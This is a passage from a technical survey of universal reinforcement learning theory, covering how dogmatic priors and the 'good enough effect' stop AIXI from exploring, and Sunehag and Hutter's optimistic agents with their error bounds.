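If the dogmatic machine has a weight above about 0.15, the agent presses A and never tests B. Each press gives 0.5, as all three hypotheses predict, so the weights never change. If the machine is in fact generous, the agent gets half the reward it could have had, for ever. At a weight of 0.99, no alternative could be worth more than 0.1, even if the agent gave all the remaining weight to the generous machine. The reward for A would have to fall below 0.01 per press before the agent had any reason to try something else.

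Leike and Hutter apply the result to several simple tasks. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. In a *bandit* problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, the agent can remain stuck on any machine with a positive expected payout. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this failure in the prediction task, because the prospect of losing later rewards does not affect its choices.

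This does not contradict Hutter's theorem about self-optimising policies, because the class of all computable environments includes some with traps, and no policy succeeds in all of them. The theorem can still rule out this kind of failure for an agent whose hypotheses are all ergodic MDPs, since none of them contains a permanent hell.

### A prior that leaves AIXItl with nothing to do

AIXItl is Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI. It considers programs that output an action and a lower bound on the value they will achieve. Before it starts acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps each program of at most $l$ bits for which it finds a proof that the stated bound is never too high. At every time step, it runs each remaining program for at most $t$ computation steps and takes the action of the one with the highest stated bound.

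Leike found a universal machine that defeats this procedure and named the resulting prior the *Gödel prior*. Before producing its output for step $k$, the machine spends $k$ steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If it found one, it would output a value of 2. True values never exceed 1, so no program could then pass the check.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine computes exactly what an ordinary one does. But a proof that any program passes the check would also prove that the search never succeeds, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if AIXItl reasons in Peano arithmetic, its list of approved programs stays empty, however high its limits on time, program length and proof length.

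The demand for proofs causes this failure, not the agent's beliefs, because the altered machine assigns the same probabilities as the ordinary one. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and recommends a simpler approximation that, unlike AIXItl, converges to AIXI as its computing resources grow.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, so AIXI's Pareto optimality, which holds for every prior, is no reason to prefer it. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing, for any policy and any rival said to dominate it, an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

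Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history $h'$ that both can reach. Let $\mu$ be the environment that reproduces the observations and rewards of $h'$, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is $\pi(h')$ and 0 otherwise. In $\mu$, $\pi$ earns more than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption. The environment $\mu$ is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because a program for it only has to store one finite history and one action.

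On the three-button machine, "press B for ever" failed the Pareto test against "test B, then settle". The two policies first differ after three unrewarded presses of B. We can add a machine that gives no reward for the first three presses, then 1 for ever if the fourth press is B and 0 for ever otherwise. On that machine "press B for ever" is worth 7.29 and its rival 0, so "press B for ever" now passes the test. Environments like this one need only finitely many hidden states, so the test also rules out no policy in classes much smaller than that of all computable environments.

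### Intelligence relative to a machine

On Legg and Hutter's measure, a policy's score is its value in the universal mixture, so AIXI scores highest if it uses the same prior as the measure. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can score close to 0 if the two priors differ. For any AIXI agent, there is an environment in which the agent's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. A new universal prior can give this environment a weight of 0.99 and the old mixture a weight of 0.01. Under the new measure, the agent scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

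For a fixed measure, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI score almost as low as an agent that minimises reward. The same kind of prior also gives, for any computable policy, including "do nothing", a measure on which that policy scores within any chosen margin of the maximum.

The measure is well defined and can rank policies consistently once someone has fixed a universal machine. It is not an objective measure of intelligence, because a different machine can reverse the ranking and the theory gives no reason to prefer one machine over another. Hutter had expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", but Leike and Hutter conclude that it is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

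### Why AIXI stops exploring

All these constructions use a specially chosen machine, except the proof about Pareto optimality, which involves no prior. In 2010, Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. The argument covers every fixed prior that gives all these environments positive weight, so the result is harder to blame on an unusual prior.

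Leike gives a short version of the proof, using an environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5. The other starts an expedition during which the agent receives no reward. An expedition that starts at step $t$ lasts until the agent's remaining discount weight falls to $1/t$ of what it was at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an expedition that starts at step 100 takes 44 steps.

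Suppose the Bayesian agent went on expeditions for ever. At the start of each one, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$, which shrinks to zero. The agent's forecasts about its own policy converge to the truth, so its estimate of that value must also shrink to zero. But the environment is deterministic and consistent with every observation, so its posterior weight is at least its prior weight $w$. The agent could earn 0.5 per step there by choosing the safe action, so it must estimate that its best plan, which is the policy it follows, is worth at least $w/2$. This contradicts the estimate shrinking to zero, so the agent must give up expeditions after some step $t_0$.

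Consider a second environment that is identical up to $t_0$, after which the neglected action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent has seen the same history, so it behaves the same way and keeps collecting 0.5. Its value is 0.5 below the best attainable value at every later step, so neither the gap nor its average converges to 0. Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*, because the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration would not gain more reward than it loses.

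Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because researchers usually assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and reward in a principled way. They also showed that, under geometric discounting in deterministic computable environments, an agent that explores on purpose can meet the standard that AIXI fails to meet.

### Priors as opinions

Many Bayesians would reply that priors are meant to be subjective. AIXI researcher Cole Wyeth argues this in *responses to all criticisms of aixi*. He says the choice of universal machine encodes knowledge, because the language one uses determines which concepts are simple. If an agent doesn't explore because it expects exploring to leave it worse off, he considers that reasonable behaviour rather than a flaw.

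This is a good answer to the charge that a dogmatic agent is irrational. Someone with strong reason to think that every untried button destroys the machine should leave those buttons alone, and the betting axioms support that choice. But a defender who gives this answer can no longer claim that AIXI is an objective standard of intelligence, and that is the claim Leike and Hutter set out to deny.

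Wyeth adds that people could correct the agent's misconceptions by giving it a suitable record of interactions. One recorded press of C with a reward of 1 would refute both the dogmatic machine and the harsh one. However, someone else has to risk pressing C, and Orseau's result still holds. After any finite record, the agent is again a Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over what may come next, so the same proof applies.

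To answer Orseau, a defender of the expected-reward maximiser has to question the standard, weak asymptotic optimality. Leike and Hutter doubt that it is a good criterion, partly because an agent can meet it while caught in a trap. Another reason is that the exploring agents that satisfy it have to take actions that are, by their own estimates, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the criterion requires too much exploration, failing it is not much of a defect.

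### Simplicity and the search for a natural machine

A defender who wants more than personal opinion can appeal to simplicity. The universal prior is supposed to penalise contrived hypotheses, and an environment that punishes every departure from one arbitrary policy looks contrived. But simplicity depends on the choice of universal machine. Müller illustrates this in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* with a string $s$ of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, a random program outputs $s$ with probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine can be built to output $s$ if its input is 0, and otherwise to drop a leading 1 and run the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. This machine is also universal, but it outputs $s$ with probability at least one half.

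Müller tried to make precise the intuition that the second machine is unnatural. It can imitate the ordinary machine with one extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate it. Natural machines might then be the ones that others imitate easily. After a universal machine has read some random bits, it treats the rest of its input as another universal machine would, so feeding in bits one at a time produces a random walk among universal machines. If the walk visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, those frequencies would be natural weights.

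He proved that no such frequencies exist. His proof constructs an infinite chain of universal machines in which the $i$-th leads to the next with probability $1-2^{-i}$. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.29, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least that chance of never coming back. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but someone has to choose the set.

Müller believes that every other attempt must fail too, because the same objects can always have different names. Two physicists might record the state of a gas as strings in different formats, and no fact about computation favours either format. A method that treated all such renamings alike would have to give infinitely many strings the same probability, which would have to be zero. Müller argues for this broader conclusion but does not prove it, since his theorem covers only his own method.

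One could pick a familiar reference machine and accept only machines that can imitate it, and that it can imitate, with few extra bits. Leike and Hutter show that the machine behind the indifference prior needs up to $m$ extra bits to imitate the reference machine, so this rule can exclude it if the agent has a long lifetime. The dogmatic machine needs only $\lceil -\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ extra bits, which is 7 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The number of extra bits the reference machine needs to imitate the dogmatic machine depends mainly on the length of the policy's description, which is very short for "do nothing". The machine behind the Gödel prior needs no extra bits to imitate the reference machine. The rule therefore excludes complicated dogmas but can accept simple ones.

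A bad prior might also arise without anyone designing it. Paul Christiano has argued that some short programs simulate universes whose inhabitants might deliberately influence the predictions that other civilisations derive from the universal prior. Wyeth once rejected this argument but now finds it plausible, although he considers it a needlessly complicated example of a bad prior that prevents exploration.

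The appeal to simplicity still has some force, because Leike and Hutter's theorems about bad priors are existence results. They show that AIXI's definition does not rule out dogmatic behaviour on a machine that a programmer would consider ordinary, but not that AIXI would behave that way. This does not affect Orseau's proof, which works for any machine.

### Averaging over several machines

An agent could also hedge by using several machines, most obviously by averaging their priors. But the average is itself a prior, and someone has to choose its weights. Müller wanted to use his natural frequencies as those weights.

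Averaging priors also may not dilute a dogma enough. Suppose one prior gives the dogmatic machine a weight of 0.99 and another gives it none. An equally weighted average of the two still gives it 0.495, far above the 0.15 at which the agent stops testing B. It would take six priors that give the machine no weight to bring the average below 0.15. Orseau's result applies to the average as it does to any fixed prior.

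The agent could instead keep the priors separate and act on whichever one gives the highest expected reward. In the same example, one undogmatic prior would then be enough to make the agent test B, because testing B is worth 5.87 under that prior, while pressing A is worth only 5 under the dogmatic one. Such an agent no longer maximises expected reward under a single distribution, so it is not strictly rational.

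## Acting on the most favourable hypothesis

An agent can apply the optimistic rule to priors instead of single hypotheses by keeping several priors and acting on whichever gives the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter name optimism as one remedy for AIXI's lack of exploration.

In simpler settings, researchers call the idea *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as acting as if the environment were as close to the best case as past observations allow. The standard example is the *upper confidence bound* algorithm for bandits. For each slot machine, it computes a figure that the machine's true average payout is unlikely to exceed, and it plays the machine with the highest figure. If payouts lie between 0 and 1, the 95% confidence figure is about 0.39 above the observed average after 10 plays and 0.12 above it after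 100. The algorithm therefore plays a machine because it has paid well or because there is little evidence about it. If the machine then pays poorly, its figure falls below another machine's and the algorithm switches to that one.

Most earlier optimistic algorithms handled only bandits or MDPs. Sunehag and Hutter extended optimism to any finite class of environments in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012). Their 2015 paper added axioms under which an optimistic agent counts as rational.

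### Planning over too short a horizon

Sunehag and Hutter argue for optimism on the grounds that a designer wants an agent to do well for longer than the agent can plan ahead. A plan that stops early includes the full loss from exploring but only part of the gain.

Their line of six positions shows how large the effect can be. To find out whether the reward at the right end is 1 or −1, the agent has to leave the left end, where the reward is 0, and cross four positions with a reward of −1 each. Suppose the designer wants a high total reward over 1,000 steps, but the agent plans with a discount factor of 0.9. The walk yields a total of 992 if the agent finds a reward of 1 and stays, or −9 if it finds −1 and walks back. If both are equally likely, the walk is worth 491.5 on average to the designer, but the agent, which discounts later rewards, values it at −1.5 and stays at the left end.

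An optimist considers only the case where the right end is good. The walk is then worth

$$-(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3)+\frac{\gamma^4}{1-\gamma}=\frac{2\gamma^4-1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is positive if $\gamma^4 > 1/2$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.84. If the right end is bad, the agent collects −1 for nine steps before it is back at the start, so the walk is worth $-(1-\gamma^9)/(1-\gamma)$. With even odds, the average of the two values is positive only if $2\gamma^4+\gamma^9 > 2$, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.93. Between these thresholds, the optimist walks and the expected-value agent does not.

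This argument does not support optimism when the agent's designer really does discount at 0.9. For that designer, the walk is a bad bet at even odds, but the optimist takes it anyway. The optimist also ignores how probable the good hypothesis is. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, the walk is worthwhile if the probability that the right end is good is above about 0.9%, but the optimist would walk even if it were one in a million, as long as the good hypothesis remained in its set.

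Optimism also does not fully correct for a short horizon. With a discount factor of 0.8, even the optimistic agent stays at the left end, although the designer would still want it to walk.

Sunehag and Hutter point out that a suitable prior can make an expected-value agent explore the line too. They add a third hypothesis, under which the right end gives a very high reward. With three equally weighted hypotheses and $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 2.5 is enough to raise the best value in the mixture above 3.1, the best value if the right end is merely good. The mixture then meets their condition for AIXI to be asymptotically optimal. But the designer has to put enough optimism in the right place in the prior, whereas the optimistic rule needs only the two original hypotheses.

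### Axioms that allow optimism

The strict axioms for bets exclude the optimist. Sunehag and Hutter therefore propose a looser set, stated mostly in terms of what the agent rejects. As before, $Z$ is the set of acceptable bets and $\tilde{Z}$ the set of rejectable ones. An agent is *weakly rational* if it satisfies four conditions:

1. **Disjoint completeness.** Every bet is either acceptable or rejectable, and never both.
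2. **Optimism.** If $x$ is rejectable, then $-x$ is not.
3. **Convexity of rejecting.** If $x$ and $y$ are rejectable, so is $\lambda x+\kappa y$ for any positive $\lambda$ and $\kappa$.
4. **Rejecting sure losses.** If $x$ pays less than zero in every outcome, it is rejectable and not acceptable.

Strict symmetry required an agent to accept exactly one side of a bet. Weak rationality requires it to accept at least one side, so it may accept both.

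Suppose an agent considers every probability from 1/4 to 3/4 possible for the generous machine. It accepts $(1,-1)$ because the bet has an expected payoff of 0.5 at a probability of 3/4, and $(-1,1)$ because that bet has the same expected payoff at 1/4. It rejects $(1,-4)$ because the expected payoff is negative throughout the range. A strictly rational agent could accept both of the first two bets only if it gave the generous machine a probability of exactly one half.

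Sunehag and Hutter offer two reasons for allowing an agent to act on its most favourable hypothesis. First, they argue that accepting either side of a bet need not expose an agent to a sure loss if it takes one bet at a time, because it never holds both sides at once. Second, if the agent sees an outcome only when it accepts a bet, it has to accept bets to learn. Economists usually combine sets of probabilities with caution, but in their standard problem the decision-maker's choices do not affect what it learns.

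The representation theorem for these axioms replaces the single probability vector with a set $P$ of them:

$$\Big\{x : \exists p\in P,\ \sum_i p_i x_i>0\Big\}\subseteq Z\subseteq\Big\{x:\exists p\in P,\ \sum_i p_i x_i\ge 0\Big\}.$$

The agent accepts a bet if at least one distribution in $P$ gives it a positive expected payoff, and rejects it if every distribution in $P$ gives it a negative one.

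The proof again uses cones. By the third axiom, $\tilde{Z}$ is a convex cone. If it filled the whole space, the agent would reject both sides of every bet, which the second axiom forbids. So at least one hyperplane through the origin has all of $\tilde{Z}$ on one side. Let $P$ contain every vector $p$ that is perpendicular to such a hyperplane and points away from $\tilde{Z}$, so that $\sum_i p_i x_i\le 0$ for every rejectable bet $x$. Since $\tilde{Z}$ contains all sure losses, no entry of $p$ can be negative, and rescaling turns $p$ into a probability vector.

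A closed convex cone is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it. Therefore, apart from bets on the boundary, the rejectable bets are exactly those with a negative expected payoff under every $p$ in $P$. By the first axiom, the agent accepts all other bets. Under the strict axioms, the rejectable bets filled half the space, so only one hyperplane had all of them on one side. Here they can form a narrower cone, which allows many such hyperplanes.

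Sunehag and Hutter add that $P$ never needs more distributions than there are outcomes. This is true for two outcomes, where the possible probabilities form an interval with two ends, but not for three. The distributions over three outcomes form a triangle, and if $P$ is a square inside it, the agent needs all four corners.

The optimist compares bets by their highest expected payoff under any distribution in $P$, and takes the bet for which this is largest. In an example from Sunehag and Hutter, one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8, and another returns between 0.2 and 0.85. An agent that considers all returns in each range equally likely expects 0.75 from the first and 0.525 from the second, so it takes the first. The optimist takes the second, because it could return 0.85.

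The axioms allow this choice but don't require it. An agent with a single distribution also satisfies them, as long as it accepts bets that break even. An agent whose $P$ contains every possible distribution satisfies them too, and it accepts any bet that avoids a loss in at least one outcome. The most important decision, how many hypotheses to take seriously, is therefore not settled by weak rationality. It depends on the other part of the agent, the hypothesis-generating function, which Sunehag and Hutter choose for the guarantees it makes possible.

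### Keeping a hypothesis until it fails

The simplest guarantees concern a finite class $\mathcal{M}$ of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The algorithm in Sunehag and Hutter's 2012 paper works as follows:

1. Among the hypotheses that fit the history, find the hypothesis $\nu^*$ and policy $\pi^*$ with the highest value.
2. Follow $\pi^*$, and after each step remove every hypothesis that the new observation or reward contradicts.
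3. When a contradiction removes $\nu^*$, return to the first step.

The agent does not need to repeat the search until the history contradicts $\nu^*$, because $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ remains the pair with the highest value until then. This is the *time-consistency lemma*. To prove it, suppose the agent follows $\pi^*$ for $k$ steps and collects discounted rewards of $C$, as $\nu^*$ predicted. The value of $\pi^*$ at the start was then $C+\gamma^k V$, where $V$ is its value in $\nu^*$ after the $k$ steps. Suppose some other pair $(\tilde\pi,\tilde\nu)$ now has a higher value $\tilde V$. Since $\tilde\nu$ also fits the history, it predicted the same rewards for those $k$ steps. So at the start, the agent could have planned to follow $\pi^*$ for $k$ steps and $\tilde\pi$ afterwards, which has a value of $C+\gamma^k\tilde V$ in $\tilde\nu$. That exceeds $C+\gamma^k V$, which contradicts the choice of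 $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ as the pair with the highest value at the start.

The proof assumes that the agent weighs later rewards against each other in the same way at both times, as it does under geometric discounting. It does not cover an agent that always looks exactly five steps ahead, because each new step adds a reward that the previous plan left out.

Since the class is finite, there is a last contradiction. After it, everything that happens matches the predictions of $\nu^*$, and for the optimistic policy $\pi^\circ$ we get

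$$V^{\pi^\circ}_{\mu}(h)=V^{\pi^*}_{\nu^*}(h)=\max_{\nu}\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h).$$

The final step holds because the true environment $\mu$ is still among the hypotheses. The agent therefore acts optimally from then on, even if $\nu^*$ is false. A false hypothesis can remain only if it is wrong only about actions the agent never takes, and no hypothesis that fits the history, including the true one, gives those actions a higher value than the agent is already getting. Unlike the expected-value agent at the left end of the line, the optimistic agent cannot underestimate the value of actions it has not tried.

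The same reasoning limits the number of errors larger than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, all the rewards more than $\ell$ steps away are worth at most $\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Choose $\ell$ so that this equals $\varepsilon$. If $\nu^*$ survives the next $\ell$ steps, the agent collects everything $\nu^*$ predicted for them and can fall short by at most $\varepsilon$. An error can therefore occur only in the $\ell$ steps before a contradiction. Nothing ever contradicts the true environment, so there are at most $|\mathcal{M}|-1$ contradictions, and the number of errors is at most

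$$(|\mathcal{M}|-1)\cdot\frac{-\ln\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{1-\gamma}.$$

For 11 environments, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the fraction is $-\ln(0.01)/0.1\approx 46$, so the agent makes at most about 460 errors. The value of $\ell$ itself is about 44 steps, which the formula rounds up slightly to simplify the expression. The bound grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so it does not imply that the agent eventually acts exactly optimally. That conclusion requires the preceding argument about the last contradiction.

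The true number of errors can be much lower than the bound. On the line with a bad right end and $\gamma=0.9$, the optimist makes five errors, one at each position before it reaches the end. It then discards the good hypothesis and walks back, which is the best option left. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound for two hypotheses allows 46 errors.

Sunehag and Hutter call this agent *conservative* because it keeps its hypothesis for as long as possible. A *liberal* optimist searches again at every step and may switch between hypotheses that tie for the highest value. In the 2015 paper, they prove that the liberal agent also eventually acts optimally. They extend the error bound to the liberal agent by treating it as a conservative agent with extra hypotheses, each of which behaves at every step like the hypothesis the liberal agent is then using. These extra hypotheses add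 no contradictions, since one of them fails only when the hypothesis in use fails.

### Laws that combine into environments

An error bound proportional to the number of environments is useless if there are billions of them. Sunehag and Hutter note that no method can do better for arbitrary classes, as Lattimore and colleagues had shown. In MDPs, however, known bounds grow roughly in proportion to the number of states, which is usually far smaller than the number of possible MDPs. The difference arises because a single observation in an MDP can rule out many environments. If the agent sees an action lead from one state to another, it can discard every deterministic environment in which that action leads anywhere else from that state.

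To get the same benefit outside MDPs, they divide environments into partial hypotheses called *laws*. An observation is a list of features, one of which is the reward. A law uses the history and the next action to predict some of these features. A set of laws is *complete* if, in every situation, at least one law predicts each feature. It is *coherent* if its laws never make conflicting predictions. A complete and coherent set defines exactly one environment.

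Suppose there are ten features, each permanently 0 or 1. Twenty laws, such as "feature 3 is always 1", generate all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible environments. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent removes the law and every environment that uses it. Coherence makes this possible, because if an environment could follow a law in some situations and break it in others, a contradiction would refute the environment without refuting the law.

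The error bound has the same form, except that the number of laws minus the smallest number of laws that make up a complete environment replaces $|\mathcal{M}|-1$. In the ten-feature example, this term falls from 1,023 to 10. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound falls from about 47,000 errors to about 460.

The ten-feature example only illustrates the counting, since the first observation would reveal all ten features. Laws matter more when each one applies only in certain situations. For example, an agent in a deterministic MDP with ten states and two actions might know the rewards but not where the actions lead. Each of the 20 state-action pairs has ten possible destinations, which gives $10^{20}$ environments but only 200 laws. A complete environment needs 20 laws, so the bound allows for 180 contradictions. The agent will actually meet fewer, because trying an action once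 in a state reveals its destination and removes all nine wrong laws at once.

Any class can be described by laws, if necessary with one law per environment, so the method never makes the bound worse. It helps only if the world has separable parts and the designer knows how to describe them. The 2015 journal article proves the result for deterministic laws. *Using Localization and Factorization to Reduce the Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) extends it to stochastic environments, with bounds again proportional to the number of laws.

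### Environments with chance

For environments that involve chance, Sunehag and Hutter compare likelihoods instead of waiting for a contradiction. After each step, the agent removes any hypothesis $\nu$ for which

$$\frac{\nu(h)}{\max_{\tilde\nu\in\mathcal{M}}\tilde\nu(h)}<z,$$

where $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's actions, and $z$ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

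Suppose a button gives a reward 60% of the time, but would do so only 40% of the time under a rival hypothesis. With $z=0.001$, the agent needs around 85 presses to discard the rival. With $z=0.1$, it needs around 28, but it is more likely to discard the true hypothesis after a run of bad luck. Doob's inequality, a standard result about likelihood ratios, limits this risk. The chance that a given rival ever becomes $1/z$ times as likely as the truth is at most $z$, so the chance that the agent ever discards the truth is at most $z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, which is 1% for 11 environments and $z=0.001$.

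By the theorem, with probability at least $1-z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, the agent's value eventually comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable value and stays there. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

Unlike in the deterministic case, the proof has to allow for a hypothesis that stops being the most favourable without being removed. Suppose a hypothesis predicts a large reward with probability one half on the next press, and nothing afterwards. If the reward doesn't arrive, the hypothesis is still plausible, but its best value has dropped to zero. The agent therefore has to choose a hypothesis again at every step and may never follow one hypothesis's plan for long.

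Sunehag and Hutter solve this by stitching the hypotheses together. They define an artificial environment $\hat\nu$ that behaves, after each history, like the hypothesis the agent currently considers most favourable. An induction over time steps shows that the agent's policy is worth at least as much in $\hat\nu$ as the highest value under any single hypothesis. Meanwhile, each wrong hypothesis either becomes so unlikely that the agent removes it, or ends up making the same forecasts as the true environment along the agent's path. Once all the remaining hypotheses nearly agree about the agent's own policy, so does $\hat\nu$, and

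$$V^{\pi^\circ}_{\mu}\;\approx\;V^{\pi^\circ}_{\hat\nu}\;\ge\;\max_{\nu,\pi}V^{\pi}_{\nu}\;\ge\;V^{*}_{\mu}.$$

A bound on the number of errors is harder to obtain. Sunehag and Hutter prove one only for $\gamma=0$, where the agent cares about nothing beyond its next reward. Their agent compares the highest and lowest rewards that the remaining hypotheses predict for the chosen action. If these differ by more than $\varepsilon/4$, at least one of the two hypotheses is clearly wrong, and the agent records how far each prediction was from the actual reward. It removes a hypothesis when its accumulated error is too large to be chance. With probability $1-\delta$, the number of errors is at most of order

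$$\frac{|\mathcal{M}|}{\varepsilon^2}\log^2\frac{1}{\delta},$$

up to further logarithmic factors. The removal test comes from MERL, an agent with separate exploration phases, which Sunehag and Hutter consider irrational. They conjecture that their optimist matches MERL's bound for every discount factor below 1, but they did not prove it. The proved case is a long way from the one that motivates optimism, because an agent with $\gamma=0$ never gives up reward now for reward later.

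Later algorithms use almost the same method for problems with hidden states. *Optimistic MLE* (2022) keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within a margin $\beta$ of the maximum and follows the best policy for the most favourable of them. This is the likelihood-ratio test with $\beta=\ln(1/z)$, so a threshold of 0.001 corresponds to a margin of about 6.9. *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) adapts the algorithm to quantum systems. Both divide the agent's experience into episodes, each with a fresh start, an advantage that an agent in the general setting lacks.

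These algorithms also show how much computation optimism can require. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) considers the simplest way to find the most favourable model, which is to list a fine grid of models and solve each one. For episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ hidden states, $A$ actions and $O$ observations, this takes time of order $e^{\Omega(HS^2A+HSO)}$ in the worst case. With ten steps, three states, two actions and two observations, $HS^2A+HSO$ is already 240. This is a difficulty for an argument that starts from the limited computing power of real agents, because optimism lets an agent plan over a shorter horizon but requires it to search over hypotheses as well as policies.

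### AIXI with several priors

The optimistic rule can also take whole mixtures as its hypotheses. In *Optimistic AIXI* (2012), Sunehag and Hutter replaced AIXI's single prior with a set of priors, partly to make the choice of universal machine less arbitrary. A designer who cannot decide between machines based on C, Haskell and the lambda calculus can include all three. Sunehag and Hutter say this eases the problem without fully resolving it.

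The set $\Xi$ of mixtures stays fixed, and the agent only updates each mixture on the history. Two conditions guarantee that the agent's value approaches the best attainable. First, every mixture in $\Xi$ must dominate the true environment, which holds if each mixture gives that environment positive weight. Second, from some time on, after every history, at least one mixture must be optimistic, meaning that its best value is at least the best value in the true environment. The proof uses the same stitching argument, with the forecasts of all the mixtures merging with those of the true environment along the agent's path.

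The second condition is weaker than its counterpart for AIXI with one prior, which must be optimistic at every late step, because here different mixtures can be optimistic at different steps. It is still substantial. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent with geometric discounting is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The multiple-prior agent is deterministic, and the theorem would make it strongly asymptotically optimal wherever both conditions hold. So for any finite set of universal priors, there are computable environments whose value all of the priors eventually underestimate. Using several priors makes it harder for the agent to settle for a suboptimal policy, but cannot rule it out. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later achieved strong asymptotic optimality in all computable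 environments with an agent that explores at random and has a bounded horizon.

The protection also works in only one direction, because adding priors can only make this agent bolder. On the three-button machine, one undogmatic prior is enough to make the agent test button B, however dogmatic the others are. But suppose one of the priors gives the generous machine a weight of 0.7. Under that prior, pressing C is worth 7 and testing B about 6.8. If the other priors are split evenly between the generous and harsh machines, or are dogmatic, none of them gives any policy a value above 5.9. The agent therefore presses C, which destroys the circuit if the machine is harsh.

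### Adding hypotheses over time

All these results require a finite set of hypotheses, and an optimistic agent cannot simply switch to an infinite one. A Bayesian agent can average over infinitely many environments because their weights shrink, but the optimistic rule has no weights, so there may always be another unrefuted hypothesis with a higher value. In *Learning agents with evolving hypothesis classes*, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) proposed agents that work with a limited, changing set of explicit theories. They considered this a better model of how science works than a Bayesian agent that considers every hypothesis from the start.

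In the 2015 paper, the agent adds hypotheses one by one from an infinite list. It counts the steps at which its current hypotheses differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the value they assign to its chosen policy. If the count at step $t$ is below a budget $N(t)$, which grows without limit, the agent adds a hypothesis. Otherwise, it first waits for experience to resolve these differences. New exploration starts when a newly added hypothesis is the most favourable, so the agent needs no separate exploration phase.

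For deterministic environments and $\gamma=0$, each disagreement about the next reward refutes at least one hypothesis, so there cannot be more disagreements than hypotheses added so far, and the agent eventually goes through the entire list. Once the true environment is in the set, the agent can err only at a disagreement, so its total errors are at most the number of disagreements plus a constant $C$, the number of steps before the true environment was added. If the agent also never holds more than $N(t)$ hypotheses in total, and $N(t)/t$ goes to zero, it is weakly asymptotically optimal.

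The designer thus chooses the long-run error rate, but a lower rate means the agent takes longer to consider the true environment. Suppose the true environment is 50th on the list. With $N(t)=\sqrt{t}$, the agent cannot add it before about step 2,500, and by step 1,000,000 disagreements make up at most 0.1% of its steps. With $N(t)=\log_2 t$, disagreements are much rarer, but the agent cannot add the true environment until about step $10^{15}$. The agent has to keep adding hypotheses even after it reaches the right one, because it cannot tell that it has.

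Sunehag and Hutter state the theorem for $\gamma=0$ and explain how to extend it to $\gamma>0$. In that case, a new hypothesis can change the agent's plan before anything contradicts the old one, which temporarily breaks time-consistency. Each hypothesis added after the true one can therefore cause errors in two windows of about $-\ln(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))/(1-\gamma)$ steps, one before it is added and one before it is refuted. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives at most about 92 errors per hypothesis.

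The result for stochastic environments is weaker. Suppose every environment on the list dominates the true one and, for every history, some environment on the list is optimistic. Then the agent again makes at most as many errors as there are disagreements, plus a constant. But the disagreement caused by a new hypothesis can last arbitrarily long, so the share of steps with errors need not go to zero. Sunehag and Hutter expected better results from an agent that also removes implausible hypotheses, and left this for future work. In 2016, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved convergence in mean for countable classes of stochastic environments, using an agent that picks its hypothesis at random (*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*).

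## Exploring on purpose

An optimistic agent explores only where one of its hypotheses predicts more reward than the agent is getting. If all its priors come to underestimate the reward available in the true environment, it stops exploring. Other agents take some actions specifically to learn, choosing them either at random or where they expect to learn the most. The main argument for these agents starts from a theorem about what an agent cannot do without randomness.

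### The limit on deterministic agents

In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. A policy is deterministic if each history leads to exactly one action. The result holds for every computable discount function, such as geometric discounting with a factor of 0.9. The result also covers AIXI and the optimist if they break ties in a fixed way.

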